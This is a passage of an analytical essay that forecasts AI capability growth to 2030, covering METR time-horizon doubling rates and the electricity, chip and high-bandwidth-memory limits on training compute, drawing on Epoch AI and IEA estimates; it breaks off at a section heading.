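A one-off gain raises the line for good but leaves its slope unchanged, whereas a lasting change makes the line steeper. Which of the two has occurred hardly affects forecasts for next year but largely determines those for 2030. If the horizon doubles every 131 days until the end of 2026 and every 196 days after that, it reaches a working month in September 2027, three months later than with no slowdown. By the end of 2030, it stands at about six working years, compared with 78 if there is no slowdown.

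Early evidence for a jump in progress from reinforcement learning was weaker than some people expected. In the August 2025 post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress was faster but there was no very large jump.

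*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months on average from June 2023 to February 2026 (interval 3.8 to 5.8 months). This is about 146 days, close to METR's rate since 2023. The horizons themselves are very different, at 38 hours for Opus 4.6 compared with METR's 12.

The same results also show how much a start date can do:

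| Start of the comparison | Horizon at the start | Doubling time up to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.9 hours | 4.6 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6.2 hours | 6.5 months |

OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model. Moving the start of the comparison three months later, from just before o1-preview to o1-preview itself, excludes the jump to reasoning and turns a fast trend into something close to the old seven-month one. A one-off gain would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak on its own because it comes from comparing pairs of models, each with a wide interval.

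The choice of tasks affects METR's rates in the same way. When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimated time horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Between those two models, the doubling time is about 188 days on the old suite and 148 on the enlarged one. METR attributes the difference to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, and notes that the new rate lies within the old rate's confidence interval.

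Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason to distrust a fit that starts in 2024. The horizon rose tenfold from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, in May 2024, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, and much of that rise fell within this range. This can explain some of the speed in 2024 but not the growth in 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon was always above 30 minutes and still doubled about every 113 days.

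### What 2026 adds

If reinforcement learning alone explained the earlier speed-up, growth should have started to slow during 2026. The most direct evidence suggests that it sped up again instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined one leading developer from the inside, estimates that the pace had roughly doubled. The interval is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz, and the baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Because that baseline already covers most of the earlier speed-up, this would be a second one.

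Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the pace of progress may have picked up at first for a mixture of reasons, but that METR thinks AI's own contribution to research is probably most of the reason it has stayed high. A one-off gain may therefore have started the faster pace, with AI's contribution now mostly sustaining it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still attributes some of the faster pace to reinforcement learning, arguing that part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier to make rather than from more research effort.

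Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of the pace is also not visible in the time horizon of public models. Faisal relays a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from METR's November update, which is between METR's earlier rates since 2023 and since 2024. That fits a continued fast pace better than another doubling of the pace, though a developer's internal progress could take months to show up in released models.

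A return to 196-day doublings looks less likely than it did at the start of 2026. A doubling time of about 131 days is a reasonable central assumption for the next year or so, with 196 days as the slow case. There is much less evidence for forecasts to 2030, and for those the shape of the curve matters even more than the rate.

### Straight line or bend

METR extends its trend as an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. For models from 2019 to March 2025, it found that the exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. METR also rejects the logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens out at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowing, and without it small changes in a few data points can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

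This is only weak evidence against acceleration in general. On a simple hyperbola, the horizon doubles each time the remaining time to some final date halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the last (an r of 0.5 in the OECD's notation). A poor fit for that curve is evidence against acceleration that fast, but it is little evidence for or against milder acceleration, such as an r of 0.9. For 2024 and 2025, ryan_greenblatt's figures imply that each doubling takes roughly 15% less time than the last. They would also fit a single drop in the doubling time, and two figures are too few to distinguish between these patterns.

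Whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks makes a large difference to the forecast for 2030. Both cases here start again from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, with a first doubling of 131 days. If every doubling takes that long, the horizon reaches a working month in June 2027. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it gets there in April 2027. METR's measurements are far too coarse to detect a two-month difference. Yet the horizon is 78 working years at the end of 2030 in the first case, while in the second it becomes infinite in September 2029.

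## The case for steady growth: whether training compute can keep growing

The measured trend can't show whether progress will plateau, stay steady or accelerate, so a forecast for 2030 also has to consider what causes progress. The usual argument for steady growth is based on training compute, which has grown at a nearly constant rate since 2010, through several changes of method. More compute has been the main reason models improved, so if developers can get enough chips, electricity, data and money to keep compute growing until 2030, capability should keep growing too.

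Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The trend held as researchers adopted the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later began training models to reason. Extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly well.

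Capability depends only partly on training compute. Epoch AI argues that the most important new methods let developers use more compute, and that researchers may need compute to discover them. But training compute accounts for less than half of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. The pace of capability gains has also changed while training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the ECI has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Steady growth in compute is therefore a reason to expect further progress, but not at any particular rate.

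### The largest run that each input allows

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. It considered four possible constraints: electricity, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays in passing results between chips). For each one, it projected conditions in 2030 and estimated, in FLOP, the largest training run a single developer could carry out. The lowest of the four estimates is the limit on the size of a run.

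| Input | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (80% interval) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Together these constraints gave a limit of about 2e29 FLOP, with electricity most likely to be the first constraint reached and chips the second. A training run of that size would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which itself used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2's. Extending the trend of 4.1-fold annual growth from 3.8e25 FLOP in 2024 gives almost the same figure for 2030, 1.8e29 FLOP.

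The study assessed whether such a run was feasible, but not whether anyone would pay for one that needed hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment. *AI in 2030* considered that question a year later and reached a similar figure, about 1e29 FLOP. It expected the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025, which is fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty. It named three credible causes of a departure from the trend. Society could change how it handles AI, for example if investors lost confidence or governments regulated tightly. Chips or energy could run short. Developers could also change how they produce AI, for example by automating much of their research, which could speed up progress.

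Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report, considers the arguments for a slowdown one at a time and finds most of them unconvincing. This can make the trend look safer than it is. If four independent obstacles each had a 15% chance of slowing compute growth before 2030, the chance that at least one would do so is 48%. Real obstacles overlap, since a developer with the money for chips can usually pay for power as well, so the combined risk is lower than that, but still higher than the risk from any one obstacle.

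### How many chips a run of 2e29 FLOP needs

The number of chips follows from a short formula:

chips = FLOP / (speed × utilisation × seconds)

A chip's speed is the most operations it can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can do about 1e15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

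We can check the formula against Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 4e25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

A 2e29 FLOP training run lasting six months (about 1.58e7 seconds), again at 40% utilisation, needs 2e29 / (1e15 × 0.4 × 1.58e7), or about 32 million H100s. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers doubles each chip's speed and halves the number needed.

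| Precision | Length of run | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6 months | 32 million |
| 8-bit | 6 months | 16 million |
| 8-bit | 9 months | 11 million |
| 8-bit | 2 months | 48 million |

As chips improve, fewer are needed to supply the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Each TPU was therefore equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so 6.4 million of them could replace 16 million H100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in leading systems rose 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for four more years, each new chip would be equivalent to about 16 H100s, and about a million would be enough. Analysts count in H100-equivalents because the number of physical chips needed changes as chips improve.

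By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. A six-month training run of 2e29 FLOP would need a world stock of 80 million at 8-bit precision, or 160 million at 16-bit, if one developer could use a fifth of the world's chips, roughly the share Epoch AI assumed in 2024. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, it will pass 80 million in mid-2027 and 160 million in spring 2028. If it grows only 50% a year, it will pass those levels in mid-2029 and early 2031. The 8-bit run therefore looks feasible by 2030 even if growth in chip supply slows sharply.

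### Latency and training across several sites

More chips cannot speed up every part of training. The model trains on text in batches, and chips can process the pieces of one batch at the same time, but each batch changes the model's weights, so the next cannot start until it finishes. Within a batch, the data also has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips exchange results at each layer. Larger batches reduce the number of these sequential steps, but past a certain size, enlarging them further adds little to what the model learns.

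By the usual rules of thumb, a developer trains on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each parameter, and each token takes six FLOP per parameter. A run of 2e29 FLOP would therefore train a model with 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. In batches of 60 million tokens, the run would process about 14 million batches, so finishing in six months would leave 1.2 seconds for each batch.

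Epoch AI estimates a delay of about 0.4 milliseconds per layer for each batch in a very large cluster. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, as Epoch AI assumes, the larger model would have nearly 600, and the delays would add up to about a quarter of a second, or a fifth of the time available for each batch. In a two-month run, they would take up about 60%, so latency would become a problem if developers wanted to do this much training quickly. Larger models can probably use larger batches, which would reduce the problem.

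The distance between data centres would add little delay to training. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting the main US data centre regions. The sites would need to exchange updates once per batch, and the signals would take about 0.11 seconds. The volume of data would cause a longer delay. A single 2024 network switch would take about five seconds to pass on the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a training run to around 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected links between sites to be roughly 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, at a modest cost compared with the chips.

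Training across several sites lets a developer draw on several local power supplies. Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres, though it did not say how far apart they were. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and said they had been demonstrated only below the frontier. Reinforcement learning may suit this arrangement better than pretraining, because separate sites can generate a model's practice attempts without constant communication.

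### How fast capacity is growing

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Training compute has therefore been growing about twice as fast as the supply of chips. This was possible because even the largest run used only a small share of the supply. *AI in 2030* estimates that share at about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. If runs kept growing fivefold a year without getting longer, and capacity grew 2.5-fold, the share would double every year, reaching 20% in 2028 and 80% in 2030. On these figures, the fivefold trend can't last much beyond 2030, and it would noticeably reduce the share left for other users of AI chips well before then.

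The leading developers face a similar constraint. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute grew roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half.

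These developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of it, but only for a while. If two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and over 80% in five. Epoch AI calculates that once their share stops rising, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It expects progress to continue after that, since even constant spending would add chips each year, and newer chips would be better. But compute would grow more slowly. There was little sign of a slowdown in November 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

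The computing capacity of the largest known data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth to return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million at the start of 2028. So a lack of growth in the largest site's capacity in the first half of 2027 would not be evidence of a plateau. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so forecasters can already look for most of the sites that could matter in 2028.

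### Competition from inference

Developers also need chips to serve their customers. *AI in 2030* reports that large developers have used 60% to 80% of their compute for inference, though the split varies between companies. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI expects training and inference compute to grow together, because each can partly replace the other. Evidence so far suggests that a model trained with ten times the compute can do equally good work with about a tenth of the inference compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. By using 10 for each, it could produce the same output with 20 units instead of 101. A developer that cut training compute to serve more customers would therefore need more compute overall.

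That is a good argument about the long run, but it assumes that developers can plan ahead, and demand in 2026 made that harder. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora, partly to free up compute, and Anthropic was metering use at peak hours on weekdays. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of the year. A shortage like this could delay a large training run even at a company that wanted to do it. More efficient inference has since helped. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

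### Whether the largest runs are on the 2024 path

The path in Epoch AI's 2024 study implies a size for each year's largest training run. The last column applies the formula above, assuming 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and six months of training.

| Year | Largest run on the path | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.8e25 FLOP | 3,000 |
| 2025 | 1.6e26 FLOP | 12,000 |
| 2026 | 6.4e26 FLOP | 51,000 |
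| 2027 | 2.6e27 FLOP | 210,000 |
| 2028 | 1.1e28 FLOP | 850,000 |
| 2029 | 4.4e28 FLOP | 3.5 million |
| 2030 | 1.8e29 FLOP | 14 million |

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP. That is three times the path's value for 2025 and slightly below its value for 2026. Developers may well have done larger runs since, but they seldom publish the figures, and Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025. So nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether the largest runs of 2026 are on the path.

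Colossus 2 has more than enough chips for the 2028 run in the table, and Hyperion should have enough for the 2029 one. But the chips may not all go to runs that large. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and a leading developer may choose a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times the size of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. Developers have also been moving compute from pretraining into reinforcement learning, so an analyst who counts only pretraining could see a stall even while total training compute is rising.

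Growth in training compute may also slow because runs stop getting longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because later runs with better chips and methods would overtake them. It expected frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, while *AI in 2030* cites reports that run lengths had already settled at about two months. Without longer runs, fivefold growth a year would drop to about threefold, unless developers added chips faster.

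Starting from Grok 4, threefold growth a year leads to about 1e29 FLOP in mid-2030, and 3.3-fold growth is enough for 2e29. Fivefold growth leads to 1.6e30, which is above the 2024 study's central estimate for chips and near the top of its range for electricity. A forecast of a 2e29 FLOP run by 2030 is therefore fairly cautious, because it already allows for a marked slowdown in compute growth. Continuing the fivefold trend would require a supply of power and chips well beyond what Epoch AI thought likely in 2024.

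## The electricity limit

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that electricity would probably be the first constraint developers reached. To test that, a forecaster has to convert a compute target into a power demand and compare it with how much power one developer could connect by 2030. Power at this scale is measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

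### From FLOP to gigawatts

The basic formula is

power = chips × watts per chip × overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network, the cooling and the power distribution bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, or 2.4 times as much, according to Epoch AI. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed about 27 megawatts.

The 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 is 5,000 times as large. On the same chips and over the same 72 days, it would need 136 GW, more than a quarter of average US power generation in 2023. Epoch AI's power estimate is far lower because it assumes lower-precision arithmetic, a longer run and better chips.

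| Assumption added | Power needed |
|---|---|
| None (H100s, 16-bit numbers, 72 days) | 136 GW |
| 8-bit numbers, which halve the power | 68 GW |
| A run three times as long, about seven months | 23 GW |
| Chips four times as efficient | 5.7 GW |

The same assumptions explain why a count of H100s gives such a high figure. A six-month run at 8-bit precision would need 16 million H100s, which would draw 27 GW, but that calculation leaves out six years of improvement in chips.

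Run length is the least certain assumption in the table. If frontier runs stay at about two months, as some reports suggest, the final figure is about 17 GW instead of 5.7 GW. Faster gains in chip efficiency could offset part of the increase. Epoch AI found that efficiency has improved by 26% a year across chips used in machine learning, but by 40% a year for the leading AI chips. Six years at 40% would reduce the 17 GW estimate, which assumes a 72-day run, to about 9 GW.

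### What the projections assume

In April 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW of power, 2 million chips and $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025). The estimate extends a trend since 2019 in which power requirements doubled every year. It implies 4,500 watts per chip, compared with 1,700 for an H100, because each 2030 chip should do more and draw more power. Multiplying 2 million chips by the H100's wattage would give 3.4 GW, so a forecast needs to take the chip count and the wattage from the same generation of chips.

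Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, forecast that the largest training run of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW of power. They assume that training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, that efficiency stays on trend, and that runs lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. They did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and Epoch AI warns that the upper end may not be feasible.

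The same work found that AI data centres could plausibly exceed 100 GW of capacity worldwide by 2030, with over 50 GW in the United States. The projection starts from an estimated 5 GW in the United States and assumes the country keeps half of the world's AI capacity.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, instead projects energy used over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that the total for all data centres would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's November outlook puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in its Stated Policies scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

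A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,000 TWh a year is an average draw of 114 GW. AI-focused data centres account for about 465 TWh of the IEA's April projection, or 53 GW on average. Epoch AI's 100 GW refers to capacity, and estimates it collected in 2024 suggest that data centres use 40% to 60% of their rated capacity on average. At 50%, the IEA's figure implies 106 GW of AI capacity, so the two projections for 2030 roughly agree. AI sites may run closer to full capacity than other data centres, in which case the IEA's figure implies less AI capacity.

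Epoch AI's figures imply about a tenfold rise in AI capacity, while the IEA projects that electricity use at AI-focused sites will only triple between 2025 and 2030. The IEA starts from a much higher level, perhaps because it classes more sites as AI-focused. Combining its starting level with Epoch AI's growth rate would produce a large overestimate.

The IEA expects US electricity demand to grow around 2% a year to 2030, with data centres responsible for about half of the increase, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*. US generation averages 477 GW, so five years of such growth would add about 50 GW, of which data centres would take 25 GW. If data centres used half their capacity on average, that would support about 50 GW of new data centre capacity, close to the 45 GW of new AI capacity in Epoch AI's projection. Growth of 2% is modest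 compared with that of fast-growing economies such as China, where the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts 5.5% growth in 2026.

### What is scarce

Developers can afford the electricity. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its servers, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI*. Epoch AI put the cost of a gas power plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt. It put the price data centres paid for electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $760 a year for a kilowatt of constant demand. If the data centre lasts five years, building and equipping it costs about $9,000 per kilowatt a year, so doubling the price of electricity would add only about 8% to the total.

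Getting the power to the site on time is harder.

| Item | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | IEA |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years | IEA |
| Grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places | IEA |
| New US transmission line | about 10 years | Epoch AI |

Developers can build a data centre in two or three years, according to the IEA's November outlook (cited in O'Sullivan, 2026, *Data centers and AI*), but a gas turbine ordered in December 2026 might not arrive until late 2031. Most of the turbines that will power training runs in 2030 must therefore come from orders that companies have already placed. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that developers could build gas plants in under two years, which was reasonable then, but turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers have not kept up.

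Applications for grid connections have grown far faster than the grid. In Texas, where record peak demand is 85 GW, large users had applied for 63 GW by December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026. Data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the 2024 total. The IEA cautions that developers will build only a limited and uncertain share of these projects, so applications are a poor forecast of demand. But grid operators still have to study each large project before connecting it, so the applications add to their workload.

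The IEA's 2025 report included a "Lift-Off" case in which data centre electricity use tripled by 2030. In April 2026 the IEA judged that bottlenecks had made such rapid growth less likely in the near term, even though investment was booming.

### Ways round the grid

Many US developers plan to generate power on site, mostly from natural gas. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, about a fifth of these gas projects had started clearing land or building by April 2026. The newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers had proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity of all kinds but had only 5.6 GW under construction. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and surges, which worsens the turbine shortage. The IEA estimates that such a site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas capacity for every 1 GW of demand. It expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data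 centres by 2030, which would help a great deal but not replace the grid.

Batteries can power a data centre through short electricity shortages and smooth its demand, though they don't generate any electricity themselves. An AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. In early 2026 a data centre operator signed a deal for the largest battery project yet by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous largest. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

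Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, which leaves some capacity unused the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its use during peak hours could draw on that capacity, and can sometimes connect sooner. If it stopped completely for 100 hours a year, it would lose about 1% of its computing time. Some grid operators now offer such connections, but it is unclear how many developers will accept them for sites that serve customers around the clock.

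Spreading a training run over several sites would help the largest runs most. Epoch AI expected a single campus to reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. It also estimated that the United States would have about 30 GW of AI capacity, and that the largest company would hold a third of it and could put 80% of that share into one run across several sites, which gives 8 GW. With the later projection of 50 GW, the same shares give about 13 GW. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. A 13 GW run would be far larger, however, so it depends on engineering as well as electricity.

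Developers can also build abroad. In early 2026 the Middle East had almost 10 GW of data centres in planning, and India adopted new tax incentives in its 2026 budget. But most gigawatt-scale projects announced worldwide are at a very early stage, and the IEA notes that combatants have targeted data centres in conflict zones.

### Water and local opposition

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, which can make it hard to get a permit in a dry area. Water affects where developers build more than how much they can build, because they can choose systems, such as dry cooling, that use little water but more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre uses 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment. If dry cooling raised that ratio to 1.3, a 6 GW training run would need 6.5 GW.

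Local opposition is a more serious obstacle. In the second quarter of 2025, it helped block or delay 20 US projects with an estimated investment of $98 billion, according to figures the IEA cites. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, that investment corresponds to 2 to 2.5 GW, or more if it leaves out some of the servers.

On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures to restrict their construction, across 10 states. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays this count from CNBC. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

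These votes are weak evidence about national opinion, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. A developer that loses a vote in one town can also apply in another. But moving a project can mean joining a new queue for a grid connection, and a delay of two or three years would now push many sites past 2030. Statewide limits or the loss of tax incentives, which at least 37 states offered in late 2025, would matter much more than local limits.

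### Stop, delay or higher cost

A shortage of electricity is unlikely to stop the growth of training compute before 2030. Even if developers could not connect any new power capacity, they could get 26% to 40% more computing each year from the same electricity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

The electricity limit will probably slow growth in training compute. The 13 GW that one US developer might have is enough for a training run of about 4.6e29 FLOP if it lasts seven months, or 1.5e29 FLOP if it lasts 72 days. Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, reaching those totals by mid-2030 would mean growth of 3.9-fold or 3.1-fold a year, respectively. Continuing the recent trend of fivefold growth a year until then would take about 45 GW even for a seven-month run, which no developer is likely to have.

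Halving the power to 6.5 GW would lower the estimate only to 2.7- to 3.4-fold growth a year, because the factor of two is spread over five years. Electricity is therefore a reason to expect compute growth of roughly three- to fourfold a year, with some risk of less, rather than a plateau.

The most useful figure to watch is the AI capacity that developers connect and switch on each year. According to O'Sullivan, the IEA expects 120 GW of new data centre capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI. Spread over five years, that is at least 18 GW a year for AI. If additions stay near that rate while electricity prices rise, power is making growth more expensive but not slowing it. If opening dates slip but waiting times for turbines and grid connections begin to fall, the delay should ease. An early test is whether Meta's Hyperion reaches its expected size on time,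 around the start of 2028.

A lasting electricity limit would mean that capacity additions fell for two or more years while developers held chips they could not power. The unused chips are important evidence because a shortage of chips or money could also reduce additions.

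## The chip and memory limit

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI ranked chips second to electricity among the constraints on training compute. It estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) could go into one training run by 2030. A few companies handle most of the steps in making an AI chip, and a shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips.

### The supply chain

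Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. A new design usually takes two years or more, but newcomers can enter the market. In 2026 Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs, also began shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

**Wafers.** Factories called fabs build chips' circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips. A new fab takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*.

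The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Memory makers want them too. *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (Garg, 2026) reports that the Korean memory maker plans to buy about $8 billion worth by the end of 2027.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging process mounts the logic chips, which do the calculations, beside their memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nearly all high-end AI chips use it. New packaging plants take three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), and the machines for them take six to eight months to arrive. Intel offers an alternative process.

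High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data quickly to the logic chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. SK Hynix opened its M15X plant in 2025 after two years of construction, as Asia Business Daily reported, and planned full production for 2026.

Contract manufacturers build servers by combining the packaged chips with networking, cooling and ordinary memory. This step has more suppliers and needs simpler factories, so it is less likely to hold up production for long.

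### Finding the binding step

To find the binding step, convert each step's yearly output into finished chips and take the smallest result. These formulas rearrange the ones Epoch AI uses:

chips from logic = wafers × chips per wafer × logic yield × packaging yield

chips from packaging = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

chips from memory = gigabytes × packaging yield / gigabytes per chip

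Yield is the share of output that works. Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package usually wastes the logic and memory inside it.

This example uses Nvidia's B300, which carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, and production rates from late 2025, the latest date with estimates for all three steps. TSMC could package about 70,000 wafers a month. HBM sales were $11.2 billion a quarter, or 3.2 billion gigabytes a year at an assumed $14 per gigabyte. The example also assumes 16 packages per packaging wafer at 90% yield and 30 chips per logic wafer at 70% yield.

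| Step | Yearly output | B300s it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2.6 million wafers | 48 million |
| Packaging | 840,000 wafers | 12 million |
| Memory | 3.2 billion gigabytes | 10 million |

Memory limits chip production, so more packaging or logic would not have increased output. The logic figure is based on every suitable wafer being available for AI. The four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 10% of advanced logic in 2025, but they could get more by outbidding phone makers.

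Epoch AI's usage estimates support this result. At the end of 2025, those four designers used 97% of the world's HBM and 84% of TSMC's packaging. A year earlier, they had used 64% of the HBM and 98% of the packaging. The main limit shifted from packaging to memory because TSMC almost doubled its packaging capacity in a year, while newer chips needed much more memory.

TSMC could package an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). That is enough capacity for 22 million B300s a year, but building that many would require HBM output to more than double during 2026. HBM output grew about 1.5-fold during 2025, so memory is probably still the bottleneck.

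Logic chips may be the next to run short. AI designers' share of advanced wafers rose from 7.1% in 2024 to 10% in 2025. If it keeps growing by the same factor each year, it will reach 28% in 2028 and about 55% in 2030, leaving fewer other customers to outbid. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced processes were already in short supply in the third quarter of 2026.

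### Where the extra memory came from

The four designers' use of HBM grew about 2.3-fold during 2025, much faster than supply, largely because they took over China's share. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024 and then lost most of their access. The designers now have 97% of the supply, so they cannot gain share this way again.

In 2026 much of the extra memory came from production capacity that had served phones and computers. Manufacturers have moved production lines from ordinary DRAM, the working memory in almost every device, to HBM, a premium form of DRAM. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that makers of phones, PCs and game consoles now find it hard to avoid raising prices.

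This source of extra memory is limited. If AI used half of all memory capacity, taking the other half would only double its supply, which is about nine months of growth at the recent pace. Any further growth would have to come from new plants.

### More chips and better chips

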